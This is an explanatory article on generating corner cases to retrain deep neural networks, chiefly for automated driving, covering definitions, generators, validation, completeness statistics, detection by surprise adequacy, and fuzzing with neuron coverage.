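# Generating corner cases to retrain deep learning models: methods and limits

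## What corner cases are and how retraining on generated ones works

In machine learning, a corner case is an input on which a model gives a wrong answer or is likely to give one, usually because the training data contain few inputs like it or because it lies close to the boundary between two answers. Engineers used the term earlier in hardware and software testing for a rare combination of input values. Retraining on generated corner cases means generating such inputs, adding them to the training data and training the model again. *Corner case data description and detection* (2021) describes this as one of two lines of research on the problem, the other being to adjust the model's parameters or structure. It also states that nobody can generate every real-world corner case. Much of the work concerns image recognition and automated driving, where inputs vary widely and a mistake can be fatal.

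### How a network learns, and what its test score leaves out

A deep neural network is a series of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions. To build an image classifier, developers collect images and attach the correct answer, or label, to each. The network takes an image's pixel values and computes a probability for each possible label. A loss function then measures the mismatch between these probabilities and the correct label as a single number. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, which is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 if it is 0.01.

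The training algorithm, usually stochastic gradient descent, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss on a small batch of examples, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for developers and auditors, describes this as gradually optimising the loss on the training data. Inputs missing from those data play no part in the optimisation, and rare ones play only a small part. For example, ten images of an overturned lorry in a set of a million make up one hundred-thousandth of the examples over which the loss is averaged.

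Developers check the finished model on an ordinary test set, which comes from the same source as the training data but was held back from training. If overturned lorries are as rare in the test set as in the training data, missing every one of them lowers the model's accuracy by 0.001 percentage points. A test set of 10,000 images will usually contain no overturned lorries.

Besides the rarity of some inputs, a second problem is that a network can score well by learning the wrong rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy example in which a network must tell stars from moons. In both the training and test images, the position of the shape happened to correlate with its category, and a standard network learned position instead of shape. Testing on similar images could not have exposed this, but testing on images with the shapes moved around would have.

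*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets by closely following the procedures behind existing ones, including that of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Classifiers did not generalise reliably even to these similar images, but their ranking hardly changed. An ordinary test score is therefore a fair guide to which of two models is better overall, but a poor guide to how either will behave on something unusual.

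### Three senses of the term

Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019) noted in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* that corner cases had no universally accepted definition. Papers use the term in three senses and shift between them.

The first is rarity. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, give it a precise form. If P_D is the distribution of the training set D, a new input x with correct label y is a corner case if and only if

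P_D(x, y) ≈ 0.

They separate new objects in an otherwise familiar scene, such as an unfamiliar animal on the road, from changes to the whole image, such as fog or poor light, that leave the kinds of object the same. On this definition, whether something is a corner case depends on the training data. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an earlier taxonomy listed the traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler, which drive the car under set conditions, operate only in traffic jams. By the same definition, fog stops being a corner case once developers add foggy images to the training set, whether or not the retrained model reads those images correctly.

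The second sense defines corner cases by the model's errors. In *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods for neural networks, Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) define them as inputs that result in unexpected or incorrect behaviour, and note that these need not be rare. Bolte and colleagues define them more narrowly, as relevant objects in relevant locations that a modern driving system cannot predict.

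The third is closeness to a decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the network's two highest scores are equal. A slight change in lighting may cause the network to misclassify an input near the boundary that it had classified correctly. Poretschkin and colleagues count data from class boundaries as corner cases, along with inputs too rare to appear in a random sample.

Suppose a neural network labels each part of a camera image as road, vehicle or sky, and a white trailer stands across the road under a bright sky. Few training images show anything like it, and the network gives "vehicle" and "sky" nearly equal scores, with "sky" slightly higher, so it mislabels the trailer. This input is a corner case in all three senses. An aircraft that suddenly enters the top of the image, an example from Bolte and colleagues, may be a corner case only because it is rare. If the network labels it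 correctly and confidently, there is no error or near-tie, and the aircraft usually doesn't affect the driving.

Some hazards don't fit neatly into any of the three. The catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues gives the example of a ball rolling into the road from behind a parked vehicle. A network may recognise the ball correctly, but the danger is that a child may be running after it. Schmidt and colleagues treat such situations separately because a single image does not contain the information needed to act well.

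For retraining, the most important sense of "corner case" is an input that the model gets wrong. Rarity and closeness to a boundary mainly help predict where errors will occur.

### Why developers generate them

The alternative to generating corner cases is to record real ones, but these recordings are hard to obtain. Training data contain few corner cases, if any, according to *A-Eye* (2022), which proposes having people produce them. Two human subjects can control a vehicle, and an intervention by one of them counts as a sign that the image-segmentation network has misread the scene. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) also calls corner cases scarce in datasets but important for training and verification. Many of the most valuable recordings would show a crash or a near miss, which developers cannot responsibly stage with real pedestrians.

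Generating data can also reduce the cost of labelling. Houben and colleagues describe labelled data as often very costly and time-consuming to obtain, and a driving image may need a label for every pixel. Generated data often comes already labelled. A rotated photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog", and a simulator records the identity and position of every object it places in a scene. The reliability of these labels depends on the generator.

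### Four kinds of generator

The simplest generators apply transformations to existing images. They flip, crop or rotate an image, change its contrast, blur it, or erase a patch to imitate an object blocking the view. Because the developer knows how each transformation should affect the correct answer, the program can detect failures without new labels. For instance, a change of contrast should not affect a car's steering angle, so a network that steers differently afterwards has made a mistake on at least one of the two images. Transformed images are easy to produce, but they stay close to the originals and cannot introduce new content, such as a new kind of animal on the road.

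A search algorithm uses the model's responses to decide what to try next. With access to the weights, it can compute how each pixel affects the output and change the pixels to make a failure more likely. Without that access, it can still vary the input, watch the output scores and keep the most promising variants. Search is the usual source of adversarial examples, which differ slightly from an input the model handles correctly, often too slightly for a person to notice, yet produce a badly wrong output. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, consider such pixel-level changes more relevant to security testing than to everyday failures, because a camera would rarely record such a pattern unless it had malfunctioned. But Poretschkin and colleagues think adversarial examples reflect model weaknesses that also matter outside attacks.

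Simulators build a scene out of objects, roads and physical rules, then render what a camera would record. A developer can put a cyclist behind a van and repeat the encounter at twenty different speeds. Houben and colleagues describe a detector built on the driving simulator Carla. It compares the true state of the simulated world with the state the driving agents have perceived, and records conflicts such as collisions. The weak point of simulators is appearance, because a network trained on rendered streets may do worse on photographed ones. Houben and colleagues call adaptation from synthetic to real data a core challenge. In *CARLA-GS*, Huang, Ma and Ke (2026) try to narrow the gap by using separate modules to produce feasible vehicle motion and photorealistic images of it.

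Generative models learn from real examples what the data look like, and produce new examples of the same sort. Many recent ones are diffusion models. To train one, a program mixes random noise into a real image x₀ in many small steps until only noise is left. After t steps the image is

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε,

where ε is the noise and a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows. A network receives the noisy image and the step number and learns to estimate ε, with the squared error of the estimate as its loss. Generation runs the other way. The program starts from pure noise, uses the network's estimate to remove a little of it, and repeats this tens or hundreds of times. Early steps settle the broad layout and later ones the detail, and the end product is a new picture that resembles the training images. A text description, given to the network as a further input, steers the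 picture towards a deer on a wet motorway, say.

Developers can also steer generation towards dangerous scenarios. Xu et al. (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe SAFE-SIM, a system that generates driving scenarios. At every denoising step, a loss function pushes the scenario towards a collision between the car under test and an adversary, while other terms keep the adversary on the road and stop the remaining vehicles from hitting one another. Huang and colleagues say that diffusion methods still fall short on physical realism and on consistency across space and time. A more basic limit, which Riccio and Tonella observe of generative models generally, is that the output can only be as good as the model and its training set. For example, a model is unlikely to generate deer well if its training set contains none.

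### The retraining loop

Whichever generator a developer uses, they have to check whether the generated inputs are valid, whether their labels are correct, whether the improvement extends to failures the generator did not produce, and how much performance the model loses on ordinary inputs.

The retraining loop begins with finding a weakness or generating inputs that reveal one. Poretschkin and colleagues describe a classifier meant to distinguish ships from other objects. A heat map of the image regions that influenced its decisions showed that it relied on the pattern of the waves rather than on the ship. Its developers then retrained it on images with a wider variety of waves.

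Most test generators start from a seed, an input with a known label, and assume that a small change leaves the correct label the same. That assumption fails if a handwritten 4 is distorted so much that it becomes a 9. A classifier that answers "9" is then right, and retraining it on that image with the label "4" teaches it a mistake. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) measured how often inputs that fooled a classifier had kept their seed's label. With diffusion models, the share reached 92.86% at best. It was above 86% for ImageNet's pizza class, but nearly half of the labels were wrong for teddy bears, so a generator's average is a poor guide to any particular class.

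The developer then discards invalid inputs. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human expert can confidently assign it a label from the task. The model cannot make this check, because an animal classifier will label a picture of a car as an animal. A valid input need not be realistic, since a crudely edited dog can still be recognisable as a dog. Riccio and Tonella had 220 human assessors and two automated validators judge the output of five generators on three classification tasks. The automated validators accepted 84% of the inputs and matched human judgement with 78% accuracy.

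Both validators use a second network that has learned to compress and reconstruct the original training images, and they mark an input as invalid if the network reconstructs it poorly. This is a problem for corner cases because the network may also poorly reconstruct an unusual but recognisable image. Riccio and Tonella found the validators unreliable on some simple images that people accepted but that differed from the original dataset. A strict automatic filter may therefore reject the examples the developer wanted.

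Retraining can continue from the existing weights or start from scratch. Developers normally mix the new examples with the original data, since training on the new ones alone can make the network perform worse on the original data. They may also present corner cases more often than they occur naturally, as Bolte and colleagues suggest for underrepresented critical situations. The retrained model has different weak points, so developers can then search for new corner cases.

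Testing a retrained model requires three separate datasets, one of which is the ordinary test set. This set is mainly used to check whether performance has dropped. A drop means that learning the corner cases made the model worse on common inputs, which matters a great deal when they make up nearly all the inputs it will receive. A gain is welcome, but it mostly shows that the extra data helped with common inputs.

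Held-out generated data come from the same generator as the generated training examples but are not used in training. A gain on them shows that the network has learned more than the individual examples, but it may still have learned only patterns specific to that generator. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that a network trained on images rotated by 90° can overfit to that rotation and remain fragile at 45°. A test set of further 90° rotations would never reveal this weakness. Failures from a different generator are a harder test and a better measure of transfer.

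Real examples of rare events give the most direct evidence of how often the model will fail in use. Poretschkin and colleagues require test data from the actual application domain whenever developers have trained on synthetic data. But such test sets are small. If a model gets 30 of 50 real cases right, the standard error of its accuracy is about seven percentage points, so a rise to 33 after retraining could easily be luck. The sets also contain only the kinds of event that someone has recorded. Developers also lose a test case whenever they move a real case into the training data, where it might do the most good.

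## Can real-world corner cases be listed?

Developers can deliberately generate only the kinds of corner case they have met or thought of. In *Corner case data description and detection*, Tinghui Ouyang and colleagues treat this as a decisive objection. Their abstract states that "it is not possible to generate all real-world corner cases". Their introduction says, a little more cautiously, that generating all kinds of them is "hardly possible", and concludes that the only feasible course is to detect corner cases instead. They give no argument for the claim, remarking only that it holds despite the techniques developed by companies like Tesla and Google.

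The claim that real-world corner cases can't be listed could mean that nobody can list every input on which a model might fail, or that nobody can list every kind of corner case, such as overturned lorries or children in costume. It could also mean that a model will still fail too often after retraining on any set of cases developers can feasibly produce. Only this third meaning bears directly on safety, and it doesn't follow from the other two.

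### Instances and kinds

Nobody can list every real-world corner case, but this hardly matters. There are more than 10^120,000 possible greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 shades per pixel. Most are noise, but a cyclist alone can appear at any distance, angle and speed, in any light. A model needs enough varied examples of corner cases, not a complete list, just as a classifier learns to recognise dogs without seeing every possible photograph of a dog.

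Whether anyone can list every kind of corner case depends on how broadly the kinds are defined. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) analysed highD, which contains drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. They sorted the traffic into ten categories, such as another vehicle cutting in, and used 18 tags for details such as the type, position and relative speed of nearby vehicles. Every tag occurred at least ten times in every category, so by this measure the data covered the whole list.

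They also checked whether at least one category applied at each moment of driving. None applied at about 25% of moments, because no nearby vehicle was doing anything the categories describe or there was no nearby vehicle. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead brought coverage to 100%. But that category would include both an empty lane and a lane with a mattress lying in it, so a developer could generate examples of all eleven categories without including any debris in the lane.

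The list never ends if the categories are narrower. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) observe in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* that one can always think of another type of scenario, and that adding a single new object, such as a kangaroo, may be enough to create one. Familiar objects can also make a new case. In the essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, an engineer with some thirty years in self-driving safety, compares two people holding the pole of a stop sign. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed pole, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding a portable sign, the car should stay put until the worker turns it round.

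For retraining, it makes sense to count inputs as one kind if the same new examples would fix the model's errors on all of them. The number of kinds then depends on the model as well as on the world. For example, deer and kangaroos are one kind for a network that learns from pictures of deer to brake for both animals, but they may be two kinds for another network.

### How much data it takes to meet a kind

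Suppose that a fraction p of all traffic scenarios belongs to some kind, and that a developer collects n scenarios independently of one another. The chance that all n miss the kind is (1 − p)^n. To have met it with confidence τ, the developer needs this chance to be at most 1 − τ, which gives

n ≥ ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p).

If one scenario in 10,000 is of a given kind, it takes 29,956 randomly sampled scenarios to have a 95% chance of seeing that kind at least once. For any kind that makes up a small fraction p of scenarios, the number needed for 95% confidence is close to 3/p. A hazard that a car meets once per 100 million miles therefore takes about 300 million miles of driving to find with the same confidence.

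The bound covers only one kind of scenario, and meeting every kind at least once takes longer. Hauer and colleagues treat this as the coupon collector's problem and solve it by simulation. They take the frequencies of the known kinds, add a hypothetical undiscovered kind with frequency p_new, draw scenarios at random until every kind has appeared, and repeat this many times. In one invented example, a developer has 50,000 highway scenarios of 45 kinds. When p_new is 0.0001, 46,561 scenarios are enough for 99% confidence that every kind has appeared, so the developer can treat the list as complete down to that frequency. For a kind ten times rarer, the number rises to 512,982.

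Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the method to highD. They cut the recordings into three-second scenarios with up to nine vehicles, described by position and speed, and used 9,841 of them for training. A neural network grouped similar scenarios into a maximum of 64, 128 or 256 categories. When the maximum was 256, it used 253. The table gives the number of scenarios they calculated for 95% confidence. For comparison, its first row gives the bound for the undiscovered kind alone.

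| Known categories | p_new = 0.001 | p_new = 0.0001 | p_new = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (bound) | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

A few of the simulated numbers are slightly below the bound, so they must be too low. Roßberg and colleagues call their results approximations because they ran 100,000 simulations and would have needed trillions to reach their accuracy target.

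The number of known categories barely affects how many scenarios are required when the undiscovered kind is very rare, but it matters a great deal when that kind is more common. With p_new at 0.001, going from 64 to 128 categories raises the requirement almost eightfold, because a finer division produces rare categories. The 9,841 training scenarios are enough for 64 categories but not for 128, so whether the recordings count as complete depends on how finely the network divides them. Roßberg and colleagues also balanced the data so that lane changes to either side were about as common as staying in lane. The frequencies therefore don't match real traffic, and nobody can convert the results into miles of driving.

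Hauer and colleagues also note that successive scenarios from real drives may not be independent, that p_new is hard to choose in advance, and that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios of mountain roads. So Ouyang and colleagues are right about kinds, in that no amount of data can prove a list of them complete, but data can put an upper limit on how common any missing kind is where the data were collected.

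### What the missing kinds add up to

A hazard that a car meets once per 100 million miles is a small danger by itself, but there may be many such hazards. If there were 10,000 kinds, each this rare, a car would meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average. Testing for 10 million miles would produce about 1,000 encounters with roughly 950 different kinds, since the chance of meeting any given kind would be 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. If the developers fixed all of these perfectly, the car would still meet an unfixed hazard about every 11,050 miles.

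Now suppose there are only ten kinds of hazard, each met once per 100,000 miles. The car again meets one hazard every 10,000 miles, and its early test record would look much the same. But after 10 million miles, the testers have met each kind about 100 times, and fixing all ten removes the danger.

Koopman made the same comparison with larger numbers in a 2018 talk, *Software Risk and Autonomy*. In his example, a vehicle that meets one dangerous surprise per million miles is tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each turns up about ten times. If there are 100,000, the testers see only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. His summary, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), concludes that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make autonomous vehicles acceptably safe, and that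 they will need a way to detect surprises.

On one slide, Koopman rightly put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". His arithmetic shows what would happen if the danger were spread over very many rare kinds of corner case, but it gives no evidence that the danger is spread that way.

Developers can estimate how often they will meet new kinds of hazard by counting the kinds they have met exactly once and dividing by the miles driven. In the example with 10,000 kinds, about 905 would have turned up exactly once after 10 million miles, which gives an estimate of one new kind per 11,050 miles. In the example with ten kinds, none would have turned up only once, so the estimate is zero. This method, called the Good–Turing estimate, doesn't require knowing how many kinds there are, but it works only if testers notice the hazards, sort them sensibly and drive in conditions like those of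 later use.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, consider the shape of the distribution inessential. They are concerned that safety-critical events are rare in an environment with a vast number of variables, so a network can hardly learn from them even when they are in the data. If one example in a million is critical and training uses batches of 256, about one batch in 3,900 contains a critical example.

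Liu and Feng turn this into a theorem about the gradient, the average over a batch that determines how training changes the weights. They assume that the contributions of ordinary examples average out to zero, so that only critical examples push the weights in a useful direction. Setting the ordinary contributions to zero would then leave the expected gradient unchanged while removing their noise. If the squared size of an example's contribution also has nothing to do with whether the example is critical, then

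variance with all examples ≥ (1/q) × variance with critical examples only,

where q is the frequency of critical examples. With q at one in a million, training on everything is at least a million times noisier. Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. In terms of frequency, an event ten times rarer makes the ratio ten times larger.

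The assumption about ordinary examples suits the case Liu and Feng discuss most, in which a network learns to control simulated traffic to challenge a vehicle under test. It suits an image classifier less well, since a classifier learns much from ordinary images. Liu and Feng report that existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to one, while the ratio in critical driving data often exceeds a million to one.

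Generating corner cases is still an obvious response when natural data contain too few critical events. It is the first of three remedies that Liu and Feng propose, along with better generalisation and fewer dangerous situations. In a 2022 preprint with the same title, they add that a useful set must contain near misses as well as crashes, because a network has to learn what successful avoidance looks like. Liu and Feng also observe that a safer system produces fewer failures to learn from, so each further improvement is harder to get, and generation cannot easily avoid this problem.

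### Ways to manage without a full list

**Generalisation.** The example with 10,000 kinds assumes that fixing one kind does nothing for the other 9,999. Suppose instead that they fall into 100 families, and that fixing any member fixes its whole family. A car then meets each family once per million miles on average, or about ten times in 10 million miles, and the chance of having missed a given family by then is 1 in 22,000. If fixes generalise this way, the same hazards become manageable.

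People evidently generalise in a similar way. Liu and Feng point out that a person typically learns to drive with less than a hundred hours of training. Koopman describes seeing a dog in the middle of the road and a person at the roadside, and slowing down because something seemed odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he couldn't see, and his car would have caught the leash if he had driven between the dog and the person. Liu and Feng see promise in large language models and models that combine language with vision, but note that these still produce fabricated output.

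This reply shows that the lack of a complete list doesn't rule out a safe model. It doesn't show that any particular network generalises that far, so developers have to measure that for each network. Koopman warns that retraining on a known edge case sometimes fails to fix even that case.

Engineers who use combinatorial testing assume that most failures depend on only a few factors at once. If a road scene has 40 factors that can each be present or absent, such as rain, low sun or a parked van, there are 2^40 possible scenes, about 1.1 trillion. But if every failure depends on at most two factors, nine scenes are enough to reveal them all. Each factor appears in a different set of five of the first eight scenes, and the ninth scene contains none of the factors. There are 56 ways to choose five scenes from eight, so each of the 40 factors can have its own set. For any two factors, at least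 one scene then contains both, one contains only the first, one only the second, and one neither.

Such a set is called a covering array. Covering combinations of more factors takes more scenes, but still far fewer than a trillion. There are 79,040 ways to choose three of the 40 factors and give each one of its two settings. A random scene misses any given one of these combinations with probability 7/8, so N random scenes miss 79,040 × (7/8)^N of them on average. At N = 85 this average falls below one, so some set of 85 scenes must cover them all. The same calculation for six factors gives 1,227 scenes. Wotawa (2022) presents combinatorial testing for automated driving, which uses an ontology (a structured description of what a scene can contain) to find critical scenarios.

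A covering array reduces the number of combinations to test, but it includes only factors that somebody has listed. Koopman's stop-sign example would appear in the array only if one of the 40 factors were whether the pole is fixed in the ground. Distance and speed are continuous, so engineers have to reduce them to a few values, and a network may miss a cyclist at a distance between those values. Engineers also have to remove impossible combinations. A covering array is better suited to finding failures than to retraining on them, because a single scene may reveal a weakness, but correcting it usually takes many varied examples.

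Developers can also shorten the list by restricting a system's operating domain, which is the set of conditions they design it for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or times of day. A car that never drives in snow needs no training on snow. Location matters too. Hauer and colleagues contrast European city centres, many of which separate bicycles from cars, with the mixed traffic of India. Waymo restricts where its robotaxis drive.

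Restricting the operating domain removes whole kinds of failure without any retraining, but only those that occur solely outside the domain. A ladder can fall off a van on a dry, sunlit motorway, and rain can begin in the middle of a journey, so the car must detect that it has left its domain and respond safely. Companies also want to expand, and Koopman attributes the growing concern about edge cases partly to robotaxi operators adding vehicles, miles and cities. Restriction works best where the operator controls the surroundings, as in a factory but not on a city street. A factory can keep the camera, the lighting and the product on the conveyor belt the same, so its list of corner cases may come close to complete.

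### The remaining failure rate

A safety case does not require a complete list of corner cases. The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though no component is faulty, for instance because a system misreads its surroundings. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the standard requires developers to evaluate the risk from known hazardous scenarios and to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. The number of scenarios alone does not determine the risk, which also depends on how often each one occurs and how much harm it does. Koopman likewise thinks the relevant question is whether people are willing to live with the remaining risk.

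A simple formula shows what retraining on generated corner cases can contribute:

remaining failure rate = T(1 − c·r) + d.

T is the rate of corner-case failures before retraining, per mile or per input. c is the share of T that falls in kinds covered by the generated set, r is the share of those failures that retraining removes, and d is the rate of new failures that retraining causes.

Suppose the generated set covers kinds that account for half of all failures (c = 0.5), and retraining removes 80% of those (r = 0.8) and causes no new ones (d = 0). The overall failure rate then falls by 40%, to 0.6T. A car that failed once every 10,000 miles would now fail about once every 16,700.

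Better training on the same examples could bring the rate no lower than 0.5T. Extending the set to every kind, with the same success on each, would bring it to 0.2T. To cut failures tenfold, c and r must multiply to at least 0.9, so neither can be below 0.9. New failures can also cancel the gain. If the original model fails on one input in 10,000 and retraining introduces errors on one input in 25,000, d is 0.4T and the overall failure rate returns to T.

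The factor c measures how much of T the covered kinds account for, not how many kinds are covered. Ten common kinds may account for most of T, while the 950 or so kinds in the earlier example account for only 9.5%. Developers can estimate r with held-out examples of the covered kinds, but c also depends on failures that nobody has seen. The Good–Turing estimate can help estimate c if the generated set contains only kinds that testers have seen. Developers can raise c further by generating kinds that they have imagined but never seen, though Koopman objects that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". He expects generative AI to help with some unusual combinations of ordinary things, but doubts that it will be enough.

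The formula leaves out any improvement on kinds outside the generated set. If retraining also removes a share s of the failures of those kinds, the remaining rate falls by a further T(1 − c)s. With c = 0.5 and r = 0.8 as before, an s of just 0.2 would lower the result from 0.6T to 0.5T.

### Detecting corner cases instead

Ouyang and colleagues propose leaving the model unchanged and raising an alarm when an input looks like a corner case. They build on surprise adequacy, a measure that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2019, which compares inputs by their activation traces. The activation trace α(x) of an input x is the list of output values of the neurons in a chosen layer. Two images that differ in many pixels may still have similar traces.

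To calculate the distance-based version, a program first takes the class of x and finds the training example x_a in that class whose trace is nearest to that of x. It then finds x_b, the training example from any other class whose trace is nearest to that of x_a. The score is

DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − α(x_a)‖ / ‖α(x_a) − α(x_b)‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. If x lies 2 units from its own class and the nearest other class is 10 units away from there, the score is 0.2. If the distances are 6 and 4, the score is 1.5, and the input is far from its supposed class compared with the gap between classes. The program raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

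A single odd training example can spoil this. If the training data happen to contain one image almost identical to a strange x, the top of the fraction is close to zero and the score reports no surprise. Ouyang and colleagues therefore tried three modifications. The most successful, DSA3, replaces the single examples with local averages. It takes x_a and x_b as the nearest examples to x itself in its own class and in any other, and averages each with its neighbours (20 of them, for instance) to give m_a and m_b:

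DSA3(x) = ‖α(x) − α(m_a)‖ / ‖α(x) − α(m_b)‖.

They tested the scores on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a network that classified 99.17% of 10,000 test images correctly. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen misclassified image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correctly classified one. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. When computed from the network's last layer, the original score had an AUC of 0.976 and DSA3 had an AUC of 0.997. On images altered by four standard adversarial attacks, DSA3 had AUCs between 0.923 and 0.992 and beat the original score every time.

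In a test closer to industrial use, a network had to sort photographs of metal castings into sound and defective. The original score reached only 0.799 on the last layer, compared with 0.991 for DSA3 and 0.995 for the version that used the average of a whole class.

These high numbers come from small samples. An accuracy of 99.17% on 10,000 digits leaves 83 errors to detect, and 97.90% on 715 castings leaves 15. The errors also came from ordinary test sets or known attacks, so the experiments don't show whether the score would catch a new kind of object. Ouyang and colleagues compared their versions with the original measure but not with simpler alarms, such as low network confidence. Their definition also doesn't specify whether the class of x is the true class or the predicted one. Only the predicted class is available in use, so a score that relied on the true class would have an unfair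 advantage in the experiments.

They also leave out the choice of threshold, which matters greatly when failures are rare. Suppose a model is wrong on one input in 10,000, and an alarm catches 95% of the errors while wrongly flagging 1% of correct answers. Out of a million inputs, the alarm catches 95 of the 100 errors but also flags about 10,000 correct answers. A factory could send the flagged castings to a human inspector, but a car that braked at every alarm would be dangerous.

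If an alarm catches a share q of the remaining failures in time for a safe response, it multiplies the remaining failure rate by 1 − q. With q = 0.8, the earlier 0.6T would drop to 0.12T, so detection could add a great deal to what retraining achieves. But q depends on the response as much as on the score. Robotaxi companies already use remote human assistants for situations their vehicles cannot resolve. Koopman says that getting a vehicle to know when to ask for help is far from solved, since learned systems tend to be overconfident on these inputs, and that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand the scene. That delay may be acceptable for a car stopped at a confusing road closure, but not for one approaching a pedestrian it has failed to recognise.

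## Altering test images until the classifier fails

The easiest way to generate corner cases is to start from images the developer already has. A program takes a photograph that the network classifies correctly, alters it slightly and checks whether the network still classifies it correctly. Software engineers call this fuzzing, and have long used it to crash ordinary programs with unexpected inputs. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the fuzzer also measures how much of the software its inputs have exercised, and makes further changes to the inputs that exercise new parts.

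### The fuzzing loop

*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) starts with a queue of every test image that the network already classifies correctly. The fuzzer takes an image from the queue and changes its brightness or contrast, blurs it, or adds artificial fog, rain or sensor noise. It then runs the network on the altered image.

If the network's prediction no longer matches the seed's label, the fuzzer saves the image as a corner case and stops altering it. If the prediction still matches, the fuzzer checks whether the image has increased a coverage measure. If so, the fuzzer adds it to the queue; otherwise, the fuzzer discards the image. The loop ends when the queue is empty or after a set number of rounds, which was 15,000 in the experiments.

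Mutations can therefore accumulate. A slightly darkened image may still be classified correctly, return to the queue, receive some fog and be misclassified only after a third change. Many earlier fuzzers limited the total change in pixel values from the seed image. Vekariya and colleagues dropped this limit because fog or dim light changes nearly every pixel of a real photograph. Without the limit, the fuzzer can imitate weather and lighting better, but nothing stops it from altering an image beyond recognition.

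### Neuron coverage on a four-neuron network

Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run. This is little use for a neural network, because every image passes through the same lines of code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input ran 100% of the code in most of the systems they tested, but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed measuring the neurons instead:

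neuron coverage = (neurons activated by at least one test input) / (all neurons).

A neuron combines numbers from the previous layer into one output, and it counts as activated if that output exceeds a chosen threshold. The idea is that a neuron that has never been activated, like a line of code that has never run, may hide a fault.

A toy network shows how the measure works. Each image has only two pixels, with brightness a on the left and b on the right, both between 0 and 1. The network has to say which is brighter. It has four neurons:

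h₁ = max(0, a − b)
h₂ = max(0, b − a)
h₃ = max(0, a + b − 1)
h₄ = max(0, 0.5 − a − b)

The network outputs "left" if h₁ − h₂ − h₄ is above zero and "right" otherwise. The first two neurons would be enough to solve the task. The fourth responds to darkness and should not affect the output, so including it in the formula is a fault. With a threshold of 0.2, the fuzzer might proceed as follows.

| Image | a, b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Coverage so far | Answer |
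|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 25% | left |
| Seed B | 0.2, 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 50% | right |
| A brightened by 0.1 | 1.0, 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 75% | left |
| B darkened by 0.7 | 0, 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 100% | right |

All four answers are correct and coverage is complete, but the network still has a fault. If the fuzzer darkens A by 0.7, the pixels become 0.2 and 0, the sum is 0.2 − 0 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the network wrongly outputs "right". Coverage does not guide the fuzzer toward this error. If the fuzzer first darkens A by 0.6, the answer is still correct and no new neuron activates, so it discards the image, even though darkening it slightly more would produce the error.

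The same weakness appears in an example Pei and colleagues use to motivate the measure. In it, a network that classifies images as cars or faces has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red, and it misclassifies a red-nosed clown as a car. Few tests would include a clown, and neuron coverage could reach 100% without one, because a red car and an ordinary face would activate the two neurons separately.

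### Letting models check one another

DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, compares several models trained for the same task instead of relying on the seed's label. If one self-driving model steers left and the others steer right on the same image, at least one of them is probably wrong.

DeepXplore doesn't mutate images at random. Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Suppose two models both recognise a red car. The program picks the second as the one to mislead and changes the image x to increase

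p₁(x) − λ₁ · p₂(x) + λ₂ · h(x),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to "car", h is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of the terms. The program calculates how each pixel affects this sum, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats until the models disagree. The developer can restrict the changes, for instance to making the whole image lighter or darker, or to covering a small patch.

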